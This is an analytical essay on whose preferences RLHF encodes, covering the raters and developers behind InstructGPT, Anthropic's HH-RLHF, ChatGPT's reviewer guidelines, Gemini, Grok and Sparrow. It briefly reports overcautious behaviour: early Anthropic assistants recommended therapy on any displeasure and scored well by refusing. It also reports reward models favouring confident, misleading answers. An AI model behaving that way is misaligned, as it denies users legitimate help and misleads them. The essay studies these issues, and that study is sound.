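Ouyang and colleagues print one set of instructions for judging answers to customers' prompts in the final evaluations and mention no separate version for the held-out raters, so both groups probably worked from the same definitions of helpful, truthful and harmless. The two groups may have agreed for that reason, rather than because the model had learned preferences that people share in general. The researchers could have tested this by giving some of the held-out raters no instructions, or instructions with the priorities reversed.

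The five-group test has the same limitation to a greater degree, because every rater in it had passed the screening test and had access to the chat room. It shows that the raters were nearly interchangeable. Defenders of the method can take this as a sign that the preferences are widely held, while critics can take it to mean that it hardly mattered which raters OpenAI hired, because the standard didn't come from them.

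GPT-3 was also an easy baseline to beat. Almost anybody who asks for a story will prefer a story to three more requests for stories, whatever their politics or religion. The researchers also tried a tougher comparison, improving GPT-3's performance by first showing it examples of good answers, and raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. But this too mostly tests usefulness. Ouyang and colleagues called the held-out experiment preliminary and said more work was needed on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree about what the model should do.

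### "Who are we aligning to?"

Ouyang and colleagues gave this question its own section. They observed that the literature often describes alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, in terms of "human preferences" or "human values". They wrote that their own model had learned the preferences of a particular set of raters. The instructions, the fact that the raters were doing a paid job, and their knowledge of who was paying them all affected those preferences. They then discussed the groups that had shaped the data.

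The raters wrote the answers that the model imitated and made the choices used to train the reward model. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they disagreed with one another on many examples.

Ouyang and colleagues listed themselves second among the people whose preferences the model was aligned to. They said that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to those of OpenAI, because they wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about edge cases.

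**Customers** came third, because they wrote about 80% of the reward model's training prompts and all the prompts for the reinforcement learning stage. Training therefore reflected what customers wanted to use the model for, which isn't always good for the people who use the customers' products. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a company that wants its users to spend as much time as possible on its platform. The raters couldn't see where an answer would be used, so they couldn't notice such a conflict.

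The fourth point was that OpenAI's customers didn't represent everyone who uses language models, let alone everyone affected by them. For most of the project, customers had to come through a waitlist, which had started with OpenAI employees and so leaned towards people in their networks.

Ouyang and colleagues said they aimed to show that the technique could align a model to a specific group for a specific purpose. They didn't claim that any of these groups was the right one to consult. They also didn't think that inviting more people to take part would be enough, because no system can satisfy everyone's preferences at once or make trade-offs that everyone would endorse. They suggested building models that could adopt the preferences of different groups, so that people could choose a model whose values they endorsed. But someone would still have to decide which groups to include, and a model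 made for one group might affect people outside it.

### How much the researchers conceded

The sentence about "our preferences" is unusually good evidence for the claim about where the authority lay. It is a statement against interest by the people who were there, and it gives the mechanism as well as the conclusion. It also fits the researchers' other decisions. They chose which goal came first and later reversed the order, supplied the labels that defined sensitive speech in the screening test, and postponed the question of what the model should refuse.

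The researchers also changed how they defined harm. Early in the project, raters judged whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. The change was sensible, but it also meant that the researchers chose which harms to measure.

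Critics say that the developer, not the raters, made the main normative choices. Ouyang and colleagues conceded less than this. They said that the model followed "mostly our labelers and researchers" and did not estimate each group's share. Chalkidis, reviewing this and other projects, found that raters generally kept substantial discretion once they had passed the screening, and that developers often tried to give them some of the authority. The InstructGPT instructions support this to some extent, since they let many trade-offs depend on the task and ended by telling raters to use their best judgment.

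These accounts can be reconciled because the raters and the researchers made different kinds of choices. Raters made a very large number of decisions about particular answers, often alone and apparently without correction, while the researchers made a few decisions that applied to all the answers. Raters were supposed to follow the general rules even when their own judgment differed, and the researchers wrote new rules when they wanted different ones. The claim that authority lay with the developers is therefore largely right about InstructGPT's general rules, but overstated if it means that the raters contributed only their labour.

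The same passage counts against the claim of concealment. Ouyang and colleagues made the point in their introduction as well as their discussion section, writing that the procedure aligns the model to a specific group of people and not to "any broader notion of 'human values'". The version they presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, keeps this sentence in the introduction, although it moves the longer discussion to an appendix.

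OpenAI told customers much the same thing in January 2022, before the preprint appeared in March. Its public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), names the raters and "us researchers, who provide guidance to labelers" as sources of influence. It describes guidance given through written instructions, feedback on specific examples and informal conversations. It also mentions the preferences implicit in OpenAI's policies for its API, which the preprint's list leaves out, and warns that none of this guarantees alignment with any broader group. Both documents disclosed that the developer helped shape the model's values.

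Ouyang and colleagues printed the instructions for the final evaluations, which put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but not the ones raters used for the training data, which put helpfulness first. They did state that the order had changed, so a careful reader wouldn't be misled, but someone who read only the printed instructions would get the model's priorities backwards. This omission is a fault in the documentation rather than in the name "human feedback".

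Critics have a stronger case against the abstract, which many more people read than the discussion of whose preferences the model follows. It describes training with human feedback as a promising way to align language models with "human intent", without saying whose. Critics can also point out that Ouyang and colleagues felt the need to correct the usual talk of "human preferences" and "human values", evidently because they thought readers might take such phrases to mean people in general. The correction prevented that misunderstanding for those who read on, but the phrases spread much more widely.

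## Anthropic's 2022 assistant, where raters interpreted the terms themselves

In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT preprint, the AI company Anthropic described an assistant it had trained on human feedback with much looser instructions for its raters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to test the training technique. They did not try to settle what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, and mostly let raters interpret the words "as they see fit". This makes the project the hardest early case for the charge, because if developers get their authority by telling raters what to prefer, one that mostly declines to do so should have less.

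### Raters with few instructions

The raters held open-ended conversations with a language model and could ask for help with anything that can be done in text. At each turn they saw two answers and picked one to continue with. They therefore wrote the prompts as well as judging the answers, whereas most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Anthropic later generated more prompts by having a language model imitate good human questions, and these made up 369,000 of the 506,000 prompts used for reinforcement learning.

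Bai and colleagues gave two reasons for leaving so much to the raters. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as much benefit for the resources used as a smaller, closely checked dataset. The first reason fits the role Coyne calls "evidence".

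Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not screen raters for agreement with its researchers. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would be good judges, and they spot-checked writing because that was easier than checking judgments. They recruited US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. They reviewed those 20 and kept the ones whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They also hired people through Upwork after similarly light checks.

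The crowd was therefore small. Anthropic's demographic survey covers 28 of these "select" workers, of whom 19 were white, 20 had a degree and none was over 54. Bai and colleagues thought that training in English with US-based raters probably led the model to answer one question from a US perspective. When they asked it whether two men should be allowed to marry, it said that it had no personal opinion, then based its answer on US law and US opinion polls.

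The researchers judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time. After the correction for chance used earlier for summaries, agreement was 26%, about half the 54% between OpenAI's researchers and raters in 2020. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model also scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

The 63% does not measure how far the raters' values were from the researchers'. The largest reward model, trained to predict the raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Averaging over many choices probably removed some individual slips and quirks, although earlier training on other preference data may also have helped. The reward model also picked the intended answer 86% of the time on a set of comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had prepared in earlier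 work to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. So on fairly clear cases, raters who were free to use their own standard seem to have used one close to the researchers'.

### What Anthropic still decided

Anthropic chose the two criteria, which constrained raters even without definitions. A rater who thought an assistant should above all be fair, or loyal to its user, had to express this as a view about helpfulness or harm. The researchers also gave some idea of what they meant by harm when they invited raters to get the model to use toxic language or help with harmful goals, such as planning a bank robbery.

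The researchers gave raters one explicit instruction about honesty, telling them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. But the researchers didn't expect much fact-checking, and raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. The instruction was the developer's normative choice, and raters could carry it out only in part.

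The researchers also influenced which answers the raters could choose between. Before collecting any comparisons, they trained the starting model to behave as if it had just read example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Raters therefore chose between two answers that already leaned towards Anthropic's idea of an assistant. The researchers also left out comparisons where the rater had only the weakest level of preference, so the reward model was not trained on the cases raters found closest.

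OpenAI had used a chat room to tell its raters how to handle edge cases. Anthropic set up a Slack channel for its select workers, but Bai and colleagues describe it as a way to ensure fair pay and hear about problems. They don't describe a procedure for deciding hard cases.

The researchers did, however, send the select workers some "advanced instructions" over Slack, parts of which were plainly normative. They suggested encouraging the model to admit that it is an AI, to not play along with a rater who pretends to be an old friend, and to contradict nonsensical questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta. (InstructGPT had failed on a similar question about eating socks.) Raters could also treat factual inaccuracies about important information as a kind of harm, or at least those the model stated confidently. The researchers presented all this as suggestions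 for what to try, well short of a rulebook, but the workers who received it were chosen from among the most prolific, so it may have influenced a large part of the data.

### Setting the balance between help and harm

InstructGPT's raters had instructions about which goal to put first, but Anthropic's raters rarely had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness because each goal had its own task. In one, they asked the model for help and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer, which the researchers then treated as the worse one. The balance between the two goals depended on how the researchers combined the results.

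Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks how to open a lock without the key. Answer A explains how, and answer B declines. Of the raters looking for help, 80% pick A. Of the raters looking for harm, 90% call A the more harmful answer, so A wins only 10% of those comparisons. If a share h of the comparisons comes from the helpfulness task, A wins 0.8h + 0.1(1 − h) of them overall. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the gap between the scores:

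| Share of comparisons from the helpfulness task | How often A wins | r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | −0.80 |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 70% | 59% | +0.36 |

A overtakes B once the helpfulness task supplies more than about 57% of the comparisons, although no rater has changed their mind about locks.

Raters made about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The numbers were almost equal in the first round, but nearly all the comparisons in later rounds were for helpfulness.

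The example exaggerates what happens in clear cases. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may learn to tell the two kinds of request apart and score answers accordingly. Larger models seem to do this better. When they gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest reward model but by only 1.5% in their largest. The balance probably matters most for requests that could belong to either task, which are also the ones people are most likely to argue about.

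The researchers found that by adjusting how hard they trained for each goal, they could make the finished chatbot avoid sensitive topics or almost always engage with them. This is the project's best evidence for the claim about location, because how readily an assistant should discuss sensitive topics is a major normative choice, and Anthropic could make it after the raters had finished.

Anthropic didn't always get the behaviour it wanted, though. Many early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers blamed their own procedure, in which raters picked the worse answer and the conversation continued from there. The data therefore contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, and a model could score well just by refusing. The researchers would have preferred it to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps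 talk the user out of it, as a "hostage negotiator" might. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. As with InstructGPT's evasive answer about the pumpkin, the developer had caused behaviour it didn't choose, but only the developer could correct it.

### How much the principles leave open

Anthropic released its comparisons as a public dataset, HH-RLHF, which other researchers have since used to study how much such data depends on raters' own judgment. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compared raters to judges, who have to apply general principles to cases the principles don't settle. They call the freedom this gives raters "alignment discretion".

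To measure it, they took a list of principles and asked of each one which of two answers it favours, if either. There are three possible outcomes:

- In **consensus**, at least one principle favours an answer and no principle favours the other. If "be helpful" favours "911" over "You should call the emergency telephone number" and nothing counts against it, the principles have settled the matter.
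- In **conflict**, at least one principle favours each answer. "Take an aspirin" may be the more helpful reply, while "See a doctor" does better at referring people to experts. The rater has to decide which principle matters more.
- In **indifference**, no principle favours either answer, and the rater's choice has no basis in the principles at all.

Buyl and colleagues applied this to 2,354 comparisons from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Their 21 principles came from an earlier Anthropic-linked project on public input and included "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and "The AI should be obedient to the user". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to determine which answer each principle favoured.

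The principles conflicted in 15–20% of comparisons. In the other 80–85%, they either agreed on the better response or favored neither. When they favored neither, the rater had to decide without their help, so the principles did not settle all of these comparisons.

Even when there was consensus, Anthropic's raters went against it 28.9% of the time. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary and compare current practice to a "kangaroo court" in which raters have unchecked power. Their criticism is almost the opposite of the complaint that developers hold all the authority, although Buyl and colleagues also think developers have too much discretion.

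"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for what they measured. Anthropic invited its raters to apply their own ideas of harm and never gave them these 21 principles, so a rater who departed from the principles broke no rule and may have been following a different idea of harm. Some of the disagreement may also come from GPT-4o. When other language models judged the HH-RLHF answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with GPT-4o's consensus 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because the consensus was based on its own verdicts.

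The raters for PKU-SafeRLHF went against the consensus about half as often, in 14.4% of cases. Their scheme was more detailed, with 19 categories of harm and a rule that an answer free of all of them ranks as safer than one that isn't. The difference is consistent with detailed guidelines leaving raters less room for interpretation, but it is only suggestive because the questions, answers and raters also differed.

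### What the raters rewarded

When principles conflicted, Anthropic's raters most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave low priority to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. No principle always won. These comparisons came from the task in which Anthropic had asked for the more harmful answer, so they may not reflect the raters' values in general. The raters had discretion in answering, but Anthropic had chosen the question, and the same people might have ranked helpfulness much higher in the other task.

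Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for patterns in seven datasets without starting from a list of principles. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two answers in each pair, such as one using bullet points and the other not. A language model described each difference in words, and the researchers estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

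In HH-RLHF, raters were 14 percentage points less likely to choose an answer that engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing. They were 14 points more likely to choose an answer with a neutral tone and no profanity, and 8 points more likely to choose one that mentioned children. These are correlations, so they don't prove that raters cared about the features themselves.

Raters also disliked uncertainty, whereas InstructGPT's may have rewarded it. An answer that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question was 14 points less likely to win. Anthropic's suggestions to its select workers included wanting the model to be "appropriately humble", yet the choices in the data mostly went against this. Bai and colleagues had seen a related problem in their reward model. In its three most confident mistakes on the researchers' own test, it scored a polished but misleading answer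 above an honest admission of ignorance. If the raters' taste for directness explains this, they influenced the model against the developer's wishes. Few of them would defend that influence if it were described to them as a preference for confident error.

Other groups rewarded different things. On LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers, refusing a request made an answer 31 points less likely to win, and users often voted for toxic content. Flippant jokes did well on LMArena and Reddit but badly in HH-RLHF. A developer's choice of source therefore affects the resulting model, even if the developer gives raters complete freedom.

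Movva and colleagues distinguish between the preferences people express in a dataset and those the dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair take a secular view of marriage, raters can't show that they would prefer a traditional one. Two of the seven datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but offered them different kinds of answers to choose between. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in substance. In Anthropic's project, the researchers supplied the models that wrote the answers.

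A developer can also overrule raters' choices afterwards. Movva and colleagues found that a reward model trained on LMArena votes picked the safe answer only 8.9% of the time on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons that most clearly punished refusals, the score rose to 46.2%, with no loss of performance elsewhere. That correction replaces the voters' judgment with the developer's, though many people would welcome it.

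Simple descriptions capture only part of the preferences in Anthropic's data. The features that Movva and colleagues found recovered 93% of a reward model's predictive advantage over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Part of the remainder may depend on how an answer fits the particular question. It is therefore premature to conclude that Anthropic's raters were applying a few crude rules, though it is also hard to say what standards they used.

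The raters' influence may also weaken before it reaches the chatbot. Buyl and colleagues measured the share of pairs of principles that raters and models ranked in opposite order. For two reward models that they trained on HH-RLHF, the shares were 14% and 21%. For the two chatbots trained with those reward models, the shares were 71% and 44%, slightly worse than the 69% and 39% before training. The researchers tested the chatbots by asking them to choose between answers, not by examining what they wrote. Still, a chatbot trained with a reward model that reproduces the raters' priorities won't necessarily share them.

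### Whether raters meant what they chose

All of this assumes that a rater's choice expresses a view. Ghafouri and colleagues question this, drawing on decades of survey research. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers, apparently because they answered without having an opinion. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

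Ghafouri and colleagues therefore sort responses into four kinds:

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot, which may change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A misunderstanding or a fault in the task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
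| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | Train on it and respect disagreement |

They looked for the first three in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Few datasets allow such a test, because developers seldom ask the same rater the same thing twice. The researchers found pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on scales that run up to 100. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

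One PRISM rater gave the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the model says hello back, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to essentially the same request in different words. Of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical material in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These 44 were selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show that most ratings reflect no real view, and the researchers classified them using their own judgment of what people could plausibly have views about.

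In PluriHarms, removing the inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of harm verdicts, and those raters were also more permissive. Raters with below-median inconsistency scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. A developer that removed inconsistent raters to clean its data would therefore end up with a stricter standard of harm, possibly without intending to.

Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency is biased and not just random noise. But part of the pattern could come from the scoring scale. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency test may favour severe raters even if their views are no more considered than other people's. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

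The same data also contain evidence of stability. When two PluriHarms prompts meant the same thing, raters scored them within 15 points of each other 71% of the time. The evidence on wording comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and neither dataset is Anthropic's. Scores out of 100 may also be less consistent than judgments of which of two answers is better.

In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), fifty people each compared pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

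The experiment suggests that many raters don't hold their verdicts firmly, and that their later explanations are weak evidence of why they chose as they did. But the result is less damaging to RLHF than it first appears. Nobody swaps answers in ordinary training, and people who forget which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they chose may still have had a reason for the choice. Some participants who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

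Wu also found that these participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, even less often than Anthropic's researchers had. If Anthropic's raters had been expressing common sense that most people share, the new participants should have agreed with them more often. Yet the labels evidently contain patterns that a model can learn, since Bai and colleagues report that one of their reward models predicted raters' choices correctly 67% to 74% of the time, depending on the round of data tested. Some of those patterns may be particular to the small group of people who produced most of the data.

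### A difficulty for both sides

Anthropic's raters decided what counted as harm in tens of thousands of cases. The researchers did not screen them for agreement and do not describe correcting their verdicts, so critics can't say the raters merely applied the company's standard. The company mainly chose the criteria, the raters, the answers they compared, and the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. This supports a narrower version of the claim about where authority lies, in which the developer controls the trade-off and raters supply much of the content.

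Influence isn't the same as authority, which is a problem for defenders of the term "human feedback" who might welcome that conclusion. A person who picks an answer because it sounds confident, or who would have picked the other one if the question had been worded differently, has still changed the model. But it would be odd to say the model now has that person's values, and some of its behaviour may reflect nobody's considered view.

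The obvious remedies give power back to the developer. More detailed guidelines would probably make raters more consistent, but the developer would write them. Removing inconsistent raters also requires someone to decide what counts as inconsistent. Changing nothing would preserve both the raters' influence and the noise. A developer could instead ask raters some questions twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, or have them settle on their criteria before choosing, as Wu does. These methods could help separate firm views from passing ones without dictating what those views should be, though they would make each comparison more expensive.

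Bai and colleagues were open about most of this. They published the agreement figure, the advanced instructions and their raters' demographics, and said they had avoided the question of how deployed models ought to behave. A less careful heading in their introduction announces the benefits of "Alignment with Human Values", although the humans were mostly a small group of American gig workers. The phrase "human values" could easily mislead a reader who saw only that heading, but "human feedback" describes this project more accurately than it describes InstructGPT.

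They also wrote that researchers alone shouldn't decide how AI models behave, and that private companies were making these decisions opaquely, under the control of people with a financial interest. One alternative they proposed was an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise that would build a shared dataset of preferences and give more of society a say in it. In December 2022, Anthropic published a different approach to harmlessness, Constitutional AI, in which a language model applied written principles to make the comparisons.

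## ChatGPT's reviewer guidelines and the rules that replaced some raters

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February 2023 conservatives were accusing it of political bias. The chatbot refused to write a poem about Donald Trump's "positive attributes" but praised Joe Biden as "a leader with a heart so true", according to USA Today's report *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023). The Washington Times (2023) found that it would draft a bill to defund US Immigration and Customs Enforcement but at first would not draft one to fund a border wall. *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone* (Bass, 2023) reported that right-wing commentators saw this as liberalism hard-coded into the system.

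To answer these complaints, OpenAI had to explain how much its raters, whom it called reviewers, had to do with the chatbot's politics.

### OpenAI's account of its reviewers

OpenAI replied on 16 February 2023 with a post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* The company explained that it first trains a model on internet text, then narrows the model's behaviour using data from reviewers "who follow guidelines that we provide them". The guidelines included specific instructions, such as "do not complete requests for illegal content", and more general ones, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". OpenAI said it couldn't write instructions for every possible request, so the guidelines outlined a few categories for reviewers to use when rating sample outputs.

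OpenAI also met with its reviewers every week to answer questions and clarify the guidance. It said the relationship was ongoing and that it learned a lot from their expertise. Reviewers could therefore point out problems and influence the guidelines, but OpenAI wrote them.

OpenAI told reviewers in its guidelines not to favour any political group, and wrote that any biases that emerged anyway "are bugs, not features". It promised clearer instructions on controversial figures and themes. It also said it was working to share demographic information about its reviewers, since their demographics were "an additional source of potential bias".

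That last remark shows that OpenAI saw the reviewers' job as applying its guidelines, the role Coyne calls "extension". The company worried that reviewers' own views might influence a product that was meant to follow those guidelines. If the reviewers had been there to represent the public, OpenAI would have wanted their backgrounds to affect the results, and would have published their demographics to show that the group was representative.

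The post supports the claim that developers hold authority over their models' values. It also counts against the claim that they hide it, because the post disclosed that authority to a much larger audience than the InstructGPT preprint had. OpenAI wrote that technology companies must be accountable for their policies, and that making all these decisions alone would break its commitment to avoid an "undue concentration of power". It referred to "reviewer feedback", which is less likely than "human feedback" to be mistaken for the views of humanity as a whole. But it also called aligning AI with "human values" a top priority, a year after its researchers had warned that InstructGPT was not aligned to any broad notion of human values.

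### What the guidelines required

OpenAI published only the portion of its guidelines that dealt with political and controversial topics. Kopytoff (2023), in *‘I can’t answer that’*, noted that the topics included abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. The main instructions appear in The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules*:

- On a controversial topic, the chatbot should offer to describe the viewpoints of some people and movements. Where possible, it should break a politically loaded question into simpler factual ones.
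- If a user asks for an argument in favour of something, the chatbot should generally write it, unless the request is inflammatory or dangerous.
- A request counts as inflammatory or dangerous if it promotes something that has killed people on a huge scale, such as genocide, slavery or terrorism. The chatbot may describe how historical people and movements argued for these things, but may not argue for them in its own voice.
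- The chatbot should not affiliate itself with one side or judge one group to be good or bad.

Another excerpt, which Rappler reported, warned against trying to "take the correct viewpoint on these complex topics".

The guidelines gave one example. If a user asks for an argument for using more fossil fuels, the chatbot should provide it "without qualifiers". Some reviewers may have thought a responsible answer would mention climate change, but OpenAI had settled that contested question before any reviewer saw it. If these reviewers followed the guidelines, they had to prefer an answer that left climate change out, and their ratings would not show that they disagreed.

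The guidelines were evidently meant to impose no values. They told the chatbot to stay out of political arguments, and a rule against taking sides does stop reviewers from promoting their own party. But someone still has to decide which subjects call for neutrality. OpenAI put fossil fuels on the list of things the chatbot may argue for and slavery on the list of things it may not. Few people would object to the rule about slavery, but someone who blames fossil fuels for a great many deaths could argue that they belong on the second list too. The Verge also asked whether OpenAI should be the one to draw the line between "misinformation" and "controversial statements" on a subject like climate change.

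Reviewers kept some discretion. They had to judge whether a request was inflammatory, whether a topic was controversial, and when the word "generally" allowed an exception.

### How readers responded

The writer Tim Boucher (2023) tried the fossil-fuel example on ChatGPT the day after the post appeared. He reported that its answer began with a statement that it was not within its programming to take a position on the issue, and ended with a warning about pollution, climate change and health. News outlets had earlier reported that ChatGPT refused to write the argument at all. ChatGPT was therefore breaking a rule that OpenAI had chosen as an illustration.

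This fits OpenAI's description of bias as a bug, but it complicates the charge because the developer's written policy did not determine what the chatbot did. The qualifiers may have come from the internet training text, from reviewers who disliked one-sided arguments, from a reward model that penalized taking positions too heavily, or from guidelines that OpenAI kept private.

The word "bug" also implies a standard, because software has a bug when it doesn't do what its makers intended. By this definition, an answer that followed the guidelines couldn't be biased, even if a critic thought the guidelines were slanted.

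Boucher found the post frustrating because he wanted to know OpenAI's methods, not just its intentions. He also complained that the published guidelines were dated July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. Kopytoff reported that OpenAI had updated them in December, after the launch. Boucher added that users might be able to influence the chatbot through feedback, but the owners decide what gets built. Another blogger, Greenhalgh (2023), in *linkblog*, thought OpenAI had a responsibility to shape what ChatGPT could produce, but questioned how much influence a single company should have. The Washington Times called the admission of bias significant and reported that experts suggested the bias came from the training text or from rules written by humans.

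None of these writers treated the reviewers, or people in general, as the source of ChatGPT's values. This is only weak evidence against the claim about concealment, because they had just read a post explaining who wrote the guidelines and might have understood the term "human feedback" differently without it. But conservatives had complained about the company's politics even before the post. If they were wrong about OpenAI's authority, they probably overestimated how much of the chatbot's behaviour the company had chosen.

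OpenAI later began to measure political bias more systematically. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) describes tests in which emotionally charged prompts produced the most biased answers, usually because the model expressed personal opinions, covered one side more fully or escalated the user's emotions. OpenAI's researchers told Axios that the public probably perceives more bias than they had found. They may be right, but OpenAI chose the definition of bias it tested, and some of the public may have defined bias differently.

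### When the instructions change

It is easier to see whose standard the ratings reflect when a developer changes its guidelines but the raters stay the same. A reported change at Google comes close to this. The Guardian's Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters for Google's chatbot Gemini, for an investigation that the sociologist Casilli (2025) reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*.

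In April 2025, the raters received new guidelines, which The Guardian saw. Under these, hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore and lies were not safety violations if the model was only repeating them. Rachael Sawyer, one of the raters, said the model had previously not been allowed to say racial slurs at all. Under the new rule, it could use a slur only if the user had written it first.

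Google said its hate speech policies had not changed, but in December 2024 it had added an exception to its prohibited use policy for cases "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public", such as art or education. Both accounts could be true if the general hate speech policy stayed the same and the rules for applying it changed. The new rule is easy to defend, since a chatbot that can never repeat a slur can't translate an abusive message for its recipient.

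The rule changed what counted as a correct rating, though no rater had to change their mind about slurs. Responses that Sawyer would have had to mark as violations one year were "perfectly permissible" the next. This is strong evidence that the raters were applying someone else's standard.

It is less certain that the change affected Gemini's training. Google told The Guardian that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, these raters were testing the chatbot, and the case isn't strictly an example of RLHF. But "directly" does not rule out indirect effects. Another rater also described choosing whichever of two answers better fitted the guidelines, which is how developers collect data for a reward model.

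The same rater said that when two raters disagreed, they had to meet to reach consensus, and in practice the more domineering one "bullied the other into changing their answers". Disagreement could disappear before anyone analysed the ratings, and the final rating might reflect one rater's personality more than Google's policy. She also said the guidelines changed too quickly for raters to apply them consistently. Even a developer that writes all the rules may therefore not get ratings that follow them.

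At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the reported instructions were more openly political. According to CBS News, a Business Insider investigation found that xAI told the human "AI tutors" who worked on its chatbot Grok to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok was supposed to avoid imposing opinions that confirmed or denied a user's bias, but also to avoid saying that both sides of a debate had merit when they didn't. OpenAI told its reviewers to let the chatbot describe viewpoints without looking for the correct one. A person rating the same two answers about a disputed topic could easily have had to choose differently at the two companies.

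xAI also changed Grok's treatment of contested topics without involving raters. In July 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, it altered the chatbot's internal instructions so that Grok would assume viewpoints from the media were biased. These instructions, known as a system prompt, are text that the developer places before a conversation, and changing them requires no new training. The term "human feedback" can't be what hides a decision of this kind, because no feedback was involved.

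### Asking raters about one rule at a time

Under ordinary guidelines, raters keep many rules in mind and give a single verdict, so it is hard to tell afterwards which rule determined the verdict. In September 2022, five months before OpenAI's post, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind published *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, which described a way to separate the rules. They trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions, searching the web when that helped.

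The researchers wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". They based the rules on published research about the harms of language models, and consulted an in-house legal expert about legal, financial and medical advice.

Raters had two main tasks. In one, they read several possible replies and picked the best. In the other, they received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then said whether it had. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of judgment. The rule model estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule in a conversation.

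This arrangement makes it fairly clear who decided what. The researchers decided that a chatbot shouldn't give financial advice. If Sparrow said something encouraging about index funds, a rater decided whether that counted as advice. The raters' judgment mattered because some rules were ambiguous and raters sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken them, but they couldn't add or remove rules. They had more freedom when picking the best reply.

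When the researchers trained Sparrow only on raters' preferences, raters liked its answers much more than before, but it broke the researchers' rules more often. Adding the rule model reduced the violations. When raters tried to make the finished chatbot break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

So the rules were more than a summary of what raters already rewarded. But many of the raters who chose between replies had never worked on the rule-breaking task, and Glaese and colleagues suggest they may have picked rule-breaking replies unknowingly. Some of these raters might have endorsed the rules if they had seen them.

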